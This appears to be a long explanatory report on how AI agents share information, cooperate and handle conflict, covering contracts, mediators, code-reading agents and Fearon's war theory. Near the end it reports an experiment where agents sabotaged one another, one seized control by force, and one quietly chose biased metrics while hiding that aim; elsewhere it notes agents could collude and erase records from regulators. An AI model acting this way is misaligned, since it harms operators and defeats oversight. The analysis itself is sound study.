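An agent that loses track of requests needs a simpler procedure, and a larger reward won't help it much. An agent that is indifferent (c = 0) may need only a small reward. In the jacket sellers' case (g = 0.5, c = 9, b = 16), A withholds its news because sharing would lower its profit. If A's developer simply trained it to share, A's operator would lose 9 a month whenever B stayed silent, and might well switch to another agent. A remedy therefore has to change what A earns by sharing, or make A's sharing depend on B's.

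### Sales, bonuses and penalties

A could sell its northern news to B, and any monthly price between 9 and 16 would leave both better off. At a price of 12, A gains 3 and B gains 4. If B sells its southern news at the same price, the payments cancel and each agent gains 7.

The agents have to agree on the price before the news arrives, for instance through a monthly subscription. Otherwise A would sell only bad news, since a price of 12 wouldn't cover the 89 it would lose by sharing good news.

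If agents sell their information, they won't trade it when sharing would do more harm than good. Two sellers of identical jackets (g = 1) each lose 13.9 by sharing their own news and gain 11.1 from the other's, so no price suits both. A bonus or a penalty could push them into an exchange that lowers both their profits.

Agents can also swap facts without money. In *Agreement Games in Multi-Agent Systems*, Catta, Ferrando and Malvone (2025) model an exchange that takes place only when two agents each offer the other a fact. The agents can make these agreements before the system starts running. The model is purely formal, with no experiments.

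The marketplace could instead pay a bonus for sharing. It would have to pay each seller at least 9, or 18 in total, to raise their joint profit by 14. A payer that cared only about the sellers' profits would do better to let them trade with each other. But customers also gain 23 when the sellers share, so a marketplace that wants to attract customers might find the bonus worthwhile. It would have to check that each message was true and new to avoid paying for false or repeated information.

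If the sellers have already agreed to share, the penalty for breaking the agreement must exceed 9, the amount a seller saves by withholding. If B catches only half of A's breaches, the penalty must exceed 18, and if B catches one in ten, it must exceed 90. A penalty that deters breaches costs little because nobody has to pay it, but someone must be able to collect it.

Payments between rivals can also support a cartel. If B cut its stock from 40 jackets to 35, A would earn about 102 more and B about 47 less. A could pay B 75 to do this, and both would gain at the customers' expense.

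### Selling information without giving it away

The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that information is hard to sell. Buyers want to see it before paying, but once they have seen it, they no longer need to pay. Software agents offer a way around this, because someone can erase an agent's memory of what it has read.

*Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss et al., 2024) describes a simulated marketplace built on this principle, which sold passages from 725 research papers. A buyer's agent posted a question and a budget, and sellers' agents replied with complete passages and their prices. The buyer's agent read the offers and chose what to buy, and the marketplace erased the other passages from the agent's memory.

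The researchers compared these buyers with others that saw only paper and section titles. Inspection added 17 to 18 percentage points to the rate at which GPT-4 and Llama 2 bought only the passage that answered the question, and 5 points to GPT-3.5's rate. In a separate test with Llama 2, answers based on titles alone stopped improving once the agent had spent about $50 in market credits, while inspection continued to help at higher spending.

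These are old models, and current ones would probably judge the passages better. The larger weakness is that the marketplace controlled the buyers' memory. In a real market, B would be run by its own operator, who could keep a copy of everything B read.

Special hardware could prevent this. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a computer whose contents are meant to be unreadable even to the machine's owner. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) describes how two agents could negotiate inside one. If they agree, the hardware releases the information and the payment commitment together. If they don't, the buyer leaves without the information.

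*NDAI Agreements* (2025) analyses this arrangement mathematically and finds that it still works when the agents make moderate mistakes about price, provided they have spending limits and minimum acceptable offers. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, add that outsiders can check which program is running inside the hardware, but warn that attackers have extracted secrets from such systems by observing their timing and memory use.

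Inspection helps B judge whether information is relevant, but B can't tell whether a forecast is true by reading it. In the jacket market, B could check at the end of the month. The price depends on demand and both sellers' stock, so if B can see how much A offered, it can work out what the northern news was. The sellers could require A to leave a deposit, which it would lose if its report was false.

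That deposit would have to be large. A gains 180 on average if it reports good news as bad and B believes it, which is twenty times what A saves by saying nothing. Real forecasts are also sometimes wrong by accident, so an honest seller would occasionally lose its deposit.

A prediction market pays traders for accuracy without requiring them to state a forecast. They bet on an event, and the price moves as they act on what they know. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), language-model agents traded on private clues. The typical market combined the clues well when the problem was easy, but did worse when traders had to reason through several layers of what others knew. Letting the agents talk didn't help. Newer models did better on all but the hardest problem, where their prices stayed near 50% instead of moving close to the wrong answer. A jacket seller would take part only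 if it expected to win more from its bets than it lost by informing its rival.

*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) develops a formal theory of markets in which an agent inspects information before buying it. It also derives scoring rules for training models to supply more valuable information.

All these methods can also help a cartel. Two sellers could agree on prices inside sealed hardware and then erase the conversation, so a competition authority would have no record of it to examine.

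### Contracts between learning agents

A formal contract makes payments depend on what agents do. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3.

Under the contract, a defector pays the other agent 1.5, so if only one agent defects, both get −1.5. Cooperation is now the dominant strategy, because an agent that cooperates gets −1 rather than −1.5 if its partner cooperates, and −1.5 rather than −2 if its partner defects. Each agent also wants to sign, because without the contract both would defect and get −2.

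For the jacket sellers, a fine of 10 paid to the other seller has the same effect:

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 1632, 1632 | 1626, 1631 |
| **A withholds** | 1631, 1626 | 1625, 1625 |

Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts on groups of two, four and eight learning agents. One agent proposed a contract, and any other agent could veto it. In the prisoner's dilemma with eight agents, each agent got 8 if all cooperated and 1 if all defected. Groups with contracts learned to cooperate fully. Groups without contracts learned to defect, and so did groups whose members could only give one another part of their reward. A voluntary gift after the game doesn't commit anyone in advance, so the incentive to defect remains.

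Contracts were harder to learn in a game where apples grew only if someone cleaned a river. Cleaning earned nothing, but a contract could reward it with up to 0.2 per piece of waste. With four or eight agents, ordinary training did poorly, probably because the agents had to choose contracts before they had learned what each was worth. Training worked better in two stages, with the agents first playing under random contracts and then learning which ones to propose and accept.

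The paper also proves that contracts can always produce the highest total payoff if the agents can observe everything relevant and have enough possible contracts to choose from. However, the agent that proposes the contract can keep the entire gain. In the jacket market, A could demand 7 a month from B for signing. A would then earn 1,639, and B would earn the same 1,625 as before.

Letting several agents make proposals could bring back inefficient outcomes, so a designer who wants a fairer division may have to limit the payments. The researchers defined the range of possible contracts for each game by hand, which would be much harder in a real market.

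Promises that agents make separately are less reliable than a joint contract. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025) explains that when agents promise payments, one of them can make a promise that changes the game in its own favour. One solution is to let every agent vote on the full set of promises, and to cancel them all if anyone objects. Another is for agents to make their promises in small steps.

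### How contracts compare with other remedies

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared contracts, mediators, reputation and repeated play in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. They used five language models, one of them in two versions, and told each to maximise its own points. For contracts and mediators, each agent proposed one and the group voted on which to use.

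In the table, 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switched to the models that earned the most.

| Arrangement | Average payoff | After users switch models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including records of past partners | 23% | not measured |
| Reputation, with the partner's own record only | 32% | not measured |
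| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

In theory, full cooperation can be an equilibrium under any of these arrangements except "none", so the differences in results depend on how well the models used each one. Contracts may have done best because, once the agents had accepted one, the right choice was easy to see.

The contracts didn't benefit all models equally. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114% of the cooperative payoff, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 56%. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice". They ran each combination of models only three times, so the averages are more reliable than the results for any one pairing.

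A contract can enforce a cartel as easily as an exchange of forecasts. If both jacket sellers agree to offer about 33 jackets, each can gain about 69 by secretly returning to a larger stock. A fine of 70 would make that unprofitable. A designer therefore has to restrict what agents can contract about, for example by allowing terms on sharing forecasts but not on stock or prices.

### Mediators that act and mediators that advise

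In *CoopEval*, a mediator decides for any agent that chooses to delegate to it. Such a mediator would help the two self-driving cars discussed earlier, which get 3 each if both take the motorway, or 6 and 2 if one takes the seafront road.

A mediator could promise to split the cars at random if both delegate, and to send a car to the motorway if only that car delegates. If both delegate, they get 4 each on average. If one refuses, the other takes the motorway, and the one that refused gets at most 3. Both cars therefore do better by delegating. A mediator that only gave advice would fail, because the car it sent to the seafront could ignore the advice and raise its payoff from 2 to 3.

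A mediator for the jacket sellers could pass on both pieces of news if both sellers delegated, and neither otherwise. Each seller would then get 1,632 by delegating and 1,625 by refusing. Some models don't take advantage of such an offer. GPT-4o earned only 24% of the cooperative payoff with a mediator, partly because it often didn't delegate even when delegating was clearly better.

Other mediators collect private information and pass on only a recommendation. The mediator that Erdogan and colleagues tested, for example, proposed swaps without showing either trader the other's values. This works well for bargaining because a trader who sees a proposal to swap three jackets for three learns little about exactly what each jacket is worth to the other side.

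Recommendations hide much less in the jacket market. If A knows that the northern news is good, the mediator will tell it to offer 48 jackets if the southern news is also good and 40 if the southern news is bad. A can therefore work out B's news from the recommendation, although it doesn't learn who B's customers are. A also has the same reason to lie to the mediator as it had to lie to B, so the mediator needs direct access to the sales records.

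A mediator with that access could run a cartel. It could put 33 jackets on sale for each seller if both delegate to it, and 40 for a seller that delegates alone. Each seller would earn 1,667 if both delegate, but a seller that left while the other stayed would earn at most 1,600. The cartel would therefore hold even if the sellers met only once.

### Agents that read each other's code

Human negotiators can't inspect each other's reasoning, but software agents might be able to. Conitzer and Oesterheld explain how this can make cooperation an equilibrium in a prisoner's dilemma that the agents play only once. For the jacket sellers, it would work as follows:

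1. Each operator submits a program that decides whether to share. Each program can read the other's code before deciding.
2. A's operator submits a program with one rule: share if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise withhold.
3. If B's operator submits the same program, both agents share and each earns 1,632.
4. If B's operator submits anything else, A withholds, and B can earn at most 1,625.

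This is a Nash equilibrium between the operators, called a program equilibrium. Withholding is still the better action in any given month, but the operators now choose programs, and a program that withholds makes the other agent withhold too.

This works only if the programs match exactly. Changing a variable's name would end cooperation, and agents from different companies won't have identical code. In a 2023 talk, Conitzer called the idea "very theoretical and probably very brittle".

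A designer can write a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two such programs can cooperate even if their code is different, but proving what a large piece of software will do is rarely practical.

A simpler program cooperates immediately with a probability of 1%, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what the opponent does. The 1% rule keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever, because one of the simulations eventually cooperates immediately and every program in the chain copies that choice.

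This program also gives a selfish opponent a reason to share. Suppose B uses it and A shares with probability p. B then shares with probability 0.01 + 0.99p. Raising p from 0 to 1 loses A 9 a month but gains it 0.99 × 16 = 15.84, so A does best by always sharing. If A never shares, B still shares 1% of the time and loses only 0.09 a month by doing so.

At a probability of 1%, the chain of simulations averages about 100 steps, which would take a lot of compute for a large model. Raising the probability to 10% cuts the average to 10 steps. Sharing is still A's best choice, because 0.9 × 16 is well above 9, but B now loses 0.9 a month against an agent that always withholds.

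Language models can't be read like ordinary programs, because their behaviour depends on billions of numbers, but they can write short programs to act for them. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had models write programs that could read one another's code. Some of the programs cooperated, while others maximised their own payoff or tried to deceive. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models to interpret other agents' code approximately, and tests this in both simple games and a foraging game.

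An operator could publish only the small program that controls the data feed, and use secure hardware to prove that this program is the one running. The rest of the agent, including its pricing strategy, could stay private.

Sellers could also use readable code to keep stocks low without exchanging messages, by replacing "share" in the program with "offer 33 jackets". However, the competition authority can also read the code if it is public.

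### Identity and reputation

Reputation works only if agents can recognise one another. If an agent can withhold information and then return under a new name, the others cannot punish it.

A designer could require newcomers to share for a month before receiving anything. A cheat would then lose 9 in its first month and gain 16 in its second, before everyone found out and it had to start again under a new identity. It would make 7 over the two months, compared with 14 for an established agent that shares honestly. Requiring a deposit for each new identity would work similarly.

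Even reliable identities don't guarantee cooperation. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a model in which agents on a social network hear about one another's defections. As conditions gradually change, the group that can sustain cooperation may suddenly shrink from everyone to no one. Sharing in a market could therefore seem stable until shortly before it collapsed.

Reputation also worked poorly for the language models in *CoopEval*. Agents usually punished a partner that had defected in the previous round, but they didn't reliably reward one that had cooperated. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated than with one that had no record. Adding the records of a partner's past partners made the results worse, although in theory this information helps agents distinguish fair punishment from ordinary defection.

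Designers can also change what an agent's identity reveals. *When Transparency Backfires* (2026) cites work by Giudice and colleagues, who found that agents cooperated significantly less when they knew which models the others were running on. An identity could link an agent to the operator responsible for it and to its record of keeping agreements, without naming the model.

A cartel can use the same records to find out which members have undercut the agreed price. *When Transparency Backfires* also cites a study in which agents colluded less when they could see less of their past interactions. A designer could hide past prices but still record whether each promised forecast arrived. This might limit collusion while keeping the records useful for sharing, but the cited studies don't test that combination.

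### Rules for agents that can't share everything

Sometimes a designer controls all the agents but can't give them all the same information, because of privacy rules or limited bandwidth. Grimsman's *The Impact of Information in Cooperative and Noncooperative Systems* studies how to adjust the agents' decision rules to compensate. It compares the worst equilibrium they might reach with the best possible outcome, and shows that small changes to standard rules can improve the guaranteed result in some settings.

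Suppose a company has two delivery vans that can't communicate, and two areas with 10 and 9 parcels to deliver. If both vans follow the rule "go to the area with the most parcels", they go to the same area and deliver 10 parcels between them. If the company changes the second van's rule so that it treats the busiest area as taken, that van goes to the other area and they deliver all 19.

Grimsman's result for cooperative systems applies when one designer writes the rules for every agent and each extra agent adds less to the total. It gives competing operators no reason to adopt those rules, but a software supplier that serves several competitors could use a similar rule to divide a market. If both jacket sellers' agents came from one supplier and each assumed the other would serve its own home region, customers in both regions could lose the benefit of competition without the agents exchanging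 anything.

### Proposals for markets of agents

Many of these remedies need shared institutions, such as a way to pay small amounts, a register of identities and someone to settle disputes. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes building markets that provide these for AI agents. The paper calls these markets sandbox economies because they would be partly separate from the human economy, to make a crash among the agents less likely to spread.

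In one example, a robot considers doing a paid job for another robot. To help decide whether the price is fair, it pays an online agent for a summary of where other robots are. The online agent gets its information from robots like these, so the robots can sell information as well as buy it.

Tomašev and colleagues also propose passing credit back along a chain of agents. If one agent answers a customer using facts from a second, which relied on a third, all three would receive credit for the result. This would reward agents for sharing facts that turn out to be useful, even when nobody knew their value in advance. It could help in cases where an agent never mentions an important fact because no one asks for it.

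The proposal doesn't explain how to measure each agent's contribution, which is difficult when several agents know the same fact or when a fact helps by preventing a mistake. An agent might also hold back a fact until it can claim more credit.

Some users will have better agents than others, and Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable agents negotiate better deals. They suggest giving every user the same amount of a virtual currency to spend in auctions for shared resources such as computing power. They acknowledge that a more capable agent could still bid more skilfully with the same budget.

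The paper reports no experiments, so the sandbox economy, the credit system and the equal-budget auctions have not been tested together. Individual parts have some support, since Rahaman and colleagues' marketplace let agents buy and sell information and *CoopEval* tested simple forms of reputation. Neither study shows what would happen in a large market where operators could change their agents, open new accounts and look for loopholes.

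A common market could also make collusion easier by giving rivals a permanent record of one another's bids and payments. Its operator could delay publishing individual trades or release only totals, while giving competition authorities the full record. That would make it harder for sellers to monitor a cartel, but also harder for honest agents to check that they had been credited correctly.

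## How should agents be designed for conflict?

In a zero-sum game, the agents' payoffs always add up to the same total, so no exchange of information can help both sides. Suppose a smuggler's agent picks one of two harbours and a customs agent picks one to search. If both choose at random, the smuggler gets through half the time. If the smuggler's agent reveals its choice, customs catches the smuggler every time. Because the total payoff is fixed, the receiver's benefit b equals the sender's cost c.

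In an earlier example, a seller that ordered first lost money by learning the demand figure. That can't happen in a zero-sum game, where each side has a strategy that guarantees its usual result whatever the other side believes. Information therefore never hurts the receiver, so it never helps the sender. An agent that will only play such games should share nothing.

Most conflicts are different because fighting is costly. If two sides fight over $100 and spend $20 each, they end up with $60 between them instead of $100. Both could gain from information that helped them avoid the fight or spend less on it.

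### Contests in which both sides pay

In a lawsuit, an arms race or a research race, each side pays for its efforts whether it wins or loses. In *Information sharing in contests*, Kovenock, Morath and Münster (2010) studied a simple contest of this kind between two firms, where the firm that spends more wins the prize. Each firm has private information about the prize's value.

Suppose the marketplace gives its front-page slot to whichever jacket seller spends more on promotion. The slot is equally likely to be worth $1,000 or $2,000 to each seller, independently of its value to the other.

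**If neither shares its value,** a seller with a value of 1 spends a random amount between 0 and 0.5 and breaks even on average. A seller with a value of 2 spends a random amount between 0.5 and 1.5. It could win for certain by spending 1.5, so its expected payoff is 0.5. Before the sellers learn their values, each therefore expects a payoff of 0.25. Their total spending averages 1.25.

If both sellers share information and their values are equal, they compete until neither expects any profit. If their values differ, the seller with the higher value can guarantee a win by spending 1, so it expects to gain 1. Each seller has the higher value a quarter of the time, so its expected payoff is again 0.25. Total spending falls to 1.125.

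The table gives the expected payoffs, including the cases in which only one seller shares.

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.4375 |
| **A withholds** | 0.4375, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

If B shares, A gains 0.1875 by withholding. The advantage comes from the cases where their values are equal. B can't tell whether A's value is high or low, so B competes less effectively.

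If B withholds, A gets 0.25 whether or not it shares. This tie occurs only because the example has two possible values. Kovenock and colleagues prove that with more than two, sharing is strictly dominated, meaning it leaves the sender worse off whatever the other side does. The same holds if the firms decide after learning their values.

The sellers could instead agree that both will share or neither will. Such an agreement can be an equilibrium, but they have no strong reason to make it, since each gets 0.25 whether or not they share. Sharing saves them money on promotion, but a less efficient result exactly offsets the saving. When their values differ, the seller that values the slot less wins a quarter of the time with sharing and never without it.

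People outside the contest may care more about the outcome. Kovenock and colleagues point out that society loses when effort falls if that effort has side benefits, as research does. By the same reasoning, an agreement to share is better for society if the effort harms bystanders, as fighting does. Risk-averse firms would also prefer to share, under standard assumptions about how their risk aversion changes with wealth.

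An agreement to share is harder to reach when one side tends to value the prize more. Suppose A's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and B's anything from 0 to some higher limit. B then prefers mutual sharing, but A agrees to it only if B's limit is above 2.

### When the prize is worth the same to both

The result changes if the prize is worth the same to both sides and each knows only part of its value. Suppose the slot's value is the sum of two amounts, each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000. A knows one amount and B knows the other.

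If neither shares, each seller spends $333 on average and expects a profit of $167. If both share, they know that the slot is worth the same to each of them, so they compete until each spends $500 on average and expects no profit. If only one shares, it also expects no profit, while its rival still expects $167.

Kovenock and colleagues prove that firms never agree to share information in this common-value case. Two states that pooled their surveys of a disputed oil field might likewise fight harder for it, unless they also agreed on how to divide it. Whether sharing information calms a conflict therefore depends on what the information is about.

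### Why rational opponents fight

Unlike the firms in these contests, which can only compete, the two sides in a war or a lawsuit can usually settle. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why rational leaders ever fail to settle, since both sides know in advance that fighting will harm them.

In Fearon's example, two sides have to divide $100. Either can start a war, which costs each side $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning the whole amount. War is therefore worth $30 to each. Any split that gives both sides at least $31 is better for both than fighting.

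More generally, suppose A wins with probability p, and war costs A and B the fractions cA and cB of the prize. Both prefer a settlement to war if A's share is between p − cA and p + cB. Higher costs widen this range. If each side is certain it would win, however, each expects $80 from war, and no division of $100 gives both that much.

One of Fearon's two main explanations for wars between rational opponents is that each side has private information about its strength or willingness to fight, and has reasons to misrepresent it.

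Suppose B is either weak, with a 50% chance of winning, or strong, with an 80% chance. War is worth 30 to a weak B and 60 to a strong one. A thinks there is a 20% chance that B is strong, and makes one offer that B can accept or refuse.

- If A offers 60, B always accepts and A keeps 40.
- If A offers 30, a weak B accepts and A keeps 70. A strong B refuses and fights, which leaves A with 0 on average. A's expected payoff is 0.8 × 70 = 56.

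A makes the lower offer, so war breaks out one time in five. Each war wastes 40 that the two sides could have divided.

B can't prevent this by announcing that it is strong. If A believed the announcement, a weak B would also make it, to get 60 instead of 30. In July 1914, for instance, Russia warned Germany that it wouldn't tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect on them.

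An action such as mobilising troops can be more convincing than a statement if a weak side would be unwilling to take it. But such actions are informative partly because they raise the risk of war, so they can cause the conflict they are meant to prevent.

A side may also hide its strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at 50% if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. Sharing this might have persuaded Russia to compromise, but Russia had no reason to believe claims without evidence, and revealing Japan's war plan would have made the plan less likely to work.

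### Agreements that neither side can enforce

Fearon's second explanation is that the two sides can't commit to a settlement. This problem can arise even when each side knows everything about the other, so more information doesn't solve it.

One cause is the advantage of striking first. In the $100 example, suppose the side that attacks first wins 75% of the time. Attacking first is then worth $55 to each side, and no division of $100 gives both that much. If the first attacker won only 65% of the time, each side would need at least $45, so an even split would hold. Fearon thinks an advantage large enough to rule out every settlement is rare. More often, a first-strike advantage leaves fewer possible settlements and makes other problems harder to solve.

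Repeated dealings don't help sustain cooperation if a single attack can eliminate the other side. The threat to stop cooperating works between jacket sellers because a cheated seller is still in business the next month and can carry it out.

A shift in power can also cause a war. Suppose two sides dispute a territory that yields $100 a year for three years, and the winner of a war keeps it for the remaining years. A war costs each side $20. The sides are equally strong now, but from next year side A would win 95% of the time.

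If B fights now, it expects half of $300, minus $20, or $130. If it waits, A can take everything in the last two years, because B would lose $10 on average by fighting then. Even if A offered B all of this year's $100, B would do better by fighting now. An even split every year would give each side $150, but A can't commit to keeping that split once A is stronger.

Fearon considers a third explanation, that the prize can't be divided, but finds it less convincing because the two sides can often settle the dispute with payments or a lottery. Mafia families, for instance, have reportedly allocated construction contracts by lottery to avoid wars.

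*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) describes a version that might suit AI systems. Two countries run a trusted simulation of their war and give the territory to the simulated winner. Each country has the same chance of winning as in a real war, but neither pays the cost of fighting. In the $100 example, this raises each side's expected payoff from $30 to $50. The loser must still have some reason to accept the result.

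### Disclosure with conditions attached

If B could prove that it was strong, A would offer it 60 and avoid the war. But the proof may also reveal something A could exploit. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of a country with a weak point in one of two places. Inspectors who came to assess its army would also learn which place to attack.

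In the example above, suppose that a surprise attack on B's weak point gains A 10 and costs B 30, while an attack on the wrong place costs A 15. A won't guess where to attack, because it would lose 2.5 on average. If a strong B lets the inspectors in, A offers it 60 and then attacks the weak point they saw, which leaves B with 30. B does better to keep the inspectors out and fight, since war is worth 60 to it.

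Conditional disclosure can solve this problem. It works roughly as follows:

1. Each side submits a program that decides both what to disclose and how to act.
2. B's program checks whether A's program will accept an agreed settlement and leave the weak point alone. A's program checks that B's will disclose its strength and keep to the settlement.
3. If both checks succeed, B's program discloses B's strength and weak point, and both programs carry out the settlement. For a strong B, this might be 20 for A and 80 for B, compared with 0 and 60 from war.
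4. If A's program fails the check, B's program discloses nothing and B fights.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that arrangements like this can support any feasible outcome, including efficient ones, that gives each side at least what it could secure if the others punished it. Earlier results on commitment without verifiable disclosure also required each side to have a reason not to lie about its private information. That requirement is unnecessary here because a side can refuse to deal but can't lie.

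In step 4, B's program checks A's program before disclosing B's facts. If it disclosed them first, A could submit an uncooperative program and use what it learned, which would weaken B's threat to fight.

The basic proof assumes that each program recognises the exact programs it will cooperate with. DiGiovanni and Clifton also give a more flexible version based on programs that simulate each other, like the ones that could sustain sharing between the jacket sellers. These programs occasionally disclose without checking, which makes them slightly exploitable. If they do so with 1% probability and the largest possible payoff is $100, a side can gain at most about $2 by switching to another program.

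### Where conditional disclosure fails

DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that the method needs more openness than current AI systems and human institutions have. Each side has to show that the program it submitted controls its behaviour. Reading that program may also reveal the private information it is supposed to protect.

DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest separating the code for an agent's strategy from its private information. Alternatively, copies of the agents could inspect each other inside a secure box and report only the agreed results. The box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything else. No one has tested either arrangement in a real conflict.

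B can gain from disclosing even if A's commitment is not certain to hold. A strong B gets 80 if A keeps its promise, 30 if A learns everything and breaks it, and 60 if B discloses nothing. B should therefore disclose only if it is more than 60% sure that A will keep its promise. A is strongly tempted to break it, because it would get 50 instead of 20.

If B could prove its strength without revealing the weak point, it wouldn't need such a strong commitment from A. Clifton notes in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that ordinary voluntary disclosure would then work in this example. But the two facts may be difficult to separate, and some facts may be too complex to prove at all. An agent's willingness to fight might depend on so many circumstances that others could learn it only by simulating the agent's behaviour, which would take a great deal of computation.

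Two agents may disagree about which settlement is fair even if they can disclose everything. Suppose each commits to accepting no less than $60 of the $100, without knowing what the other will demand. They must then fight, and each expects $30. Clifton suggests adding a fallback, such as a second round of bargaining that starts automatically when the first demands conflict.

Stronger powers of commitment could make conflict worse, because they help agents make and carry out threats as well as keep promises. An agent might rush to commit to a demand before its rival does, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws away the steering wheel. Monitoring may catch a dangerous commitment before it is complete, but transparency can also encourage such commitments, because an agent gains from one only if its rival can see it.

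Clifton also discusses giving agents surrogate goals. Such an agent would respond to threats against something unimportant as it would to threats against what its operator values. An opponent could then threaten the unimportant thing just as effectively, and little would be lost if the opponent carried out the threat.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Agents can come into conflict without meaning to harm one another. In an August 2026 experiment, Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite a program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. It watched the agents for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model.

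All the models quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage one another while protecting their own work. Anthropic sorted the results into four groups:

- **Force:** one agent shut the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one agent gave up.
- **Truce:** all the agents agreed to a resolution.
- **Not settled:** the conflict was still going on when the run ended.

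Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours.

The truce figure leaves out some of the damage agents did before reaching a truce. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force and then reversed what it had done. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily better coordinated, and that they can take forceful action sooner.

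In many of the successful runs, the agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't being hostile. They apologised, removed the harmful code and asked for a human to intervene. None of these agents had a strong reason to hide its instructions, so sharing them was easy once an agent thought of it. Sharing them ended the suspicion, but the three instructions still conflicted.

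In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled that question with a contest over which language produced the fastest program. The losers gave up control, much as the loser of Clifton's simulated war would have to. But one agent looked for metrics that would favour its own language while seeming neutral, and reminded itself in its private notes to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping".

A truce between agents can also fail their operators. If three people had given these instructions, two would have lost the contest without anyone asking whether they agreed to the truce. An operator might prefer that an agent pause briefly and ask, rather than settle peacefully and abandon the task.

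### Rules for agents that may face a conflict

These results suggest several rules for designers. Most of them rest on theory or observation, since Anthropic didn't compare runs with and without a remedy.

| Rule | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Don't reward an agent for its rival's losses | Theory |
| Agree on sharing before the facts are known | Theory |
| Reveal only what a settlement needs | Theory, with limited support from bargaining tests that used a mediator |
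| Don't presume hostility | Observed in Anthropic's truces, but not tested as a remedy |
| Keep a channel for avoiding accidental clashes | Tested in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but not in a serious conflict |
| Stop and ask a human | Observed in Anthropic's truces, but not tested as a remedy |

**An agent's reward can make settlement harder.** In the $100 example, a side that cares only about its own money accepts any share above $30. If each side subtracts half of the other's money from its payoff, each needs more than $43. If each subtracts all of it, the game is zero-sum, so they have nothing to gain by settling. Clifton warns that training can produce spiteful agents like these if it selects those that do best relative to their opponents.

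**An early agreement helps because neither side yet knows whether the facts will favour it.** Suppose A and B agree on inspections before B knows its own strength, and A makes a binding promise not to attack the weak point. B will then get 30 if it is weak and 80 if it is strong. The agreement raises each side's expected payoff by 4, because it removes a one-in-five chance of a war that would waste 40.

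Once B knows it is weak, it gains nothing from the inspection and may refuse if the inspection has any cost. In the front-page contest, by contrast, a seller is indifferent to mutual sharing before and after it learns its value.

**Revealing less reduces the risk of exploitation.** To settle with A, B has to prove its chance of winning, but it doesn't have to reveal its weak point or how it plans to fight. A designer could store these secrets separately in the agent's memory, where the negotiating part can't see them. B's chance of winning also needs some protection, since A could use it to offer B the least it would accept. A mediator could propose a settlement without showing either side the least the other would accept.

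**Whether an agent should assume hostility depends on how much harm a mistake would do.** Suppose an agent finds that another has overwritten its work. If the other agent is hostile, stopping to ask lowers the first agent's payoff by 5 because it loses time. If the other agent is harmless, retaliating lowers it by 20 because it starts a needless fight. Asking first is better unless the chance of hostility is above 80%.

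If a hostile agent could use the delay to do damage worth 80, that limit would fall to 20%. Backups and restricted permissions reduce the possible damage, so they make asking first safer. They would also make it harder for one agent to win by force.

**Even enemies can benefit from a communication channel for avoiding clashes.** Two patrol drones from opposing sides may both want to avoid a collision, so neither gains by lying about which way it will turn. In the prisoner's dilemma with accidental moves, messages also helped agents recover from mutual defection.

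An opponent could use the communication channel to deceive an agent or trick it into revealing secrets. A designer could limit the channel to a short list of fixed messages, such as a warning of a planned test or a request to move away. The agent should treat a message as a claim to check whenever the sender could gain by lying.

**Asking a human works only if the other agents stop too.** If one agent waits for an answer while another continues, the second gets its way. Anthropic's "passivity" results ended like this, with only one agent still active. A rival could also start conflicts to make a cautious agent stop. On a shared machine, the system could freeze everyone's changes until the operators reply, but agents that belong to opposing states have no common system that could do this.

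### Military use

*Before it's too late* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2025) describes a scenario in which one state's agent attacks computer networks and another state's agent defends them. The attacker may learn that more aggressive attacks succeed more often, and the defender may learn that hitting back works better than blocking. Each then gives the other a reason to go further, and the damage could spread to the real world without either government having decided to escalate.

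This scenario is hypothetical, but automated systems have escalated one another's behaviour before. SIPRI cites the flash crash of 2010, when interactions between high-speed trading programs contributed to a 15-minute fall in the US stock market that cost about $1 trillion.

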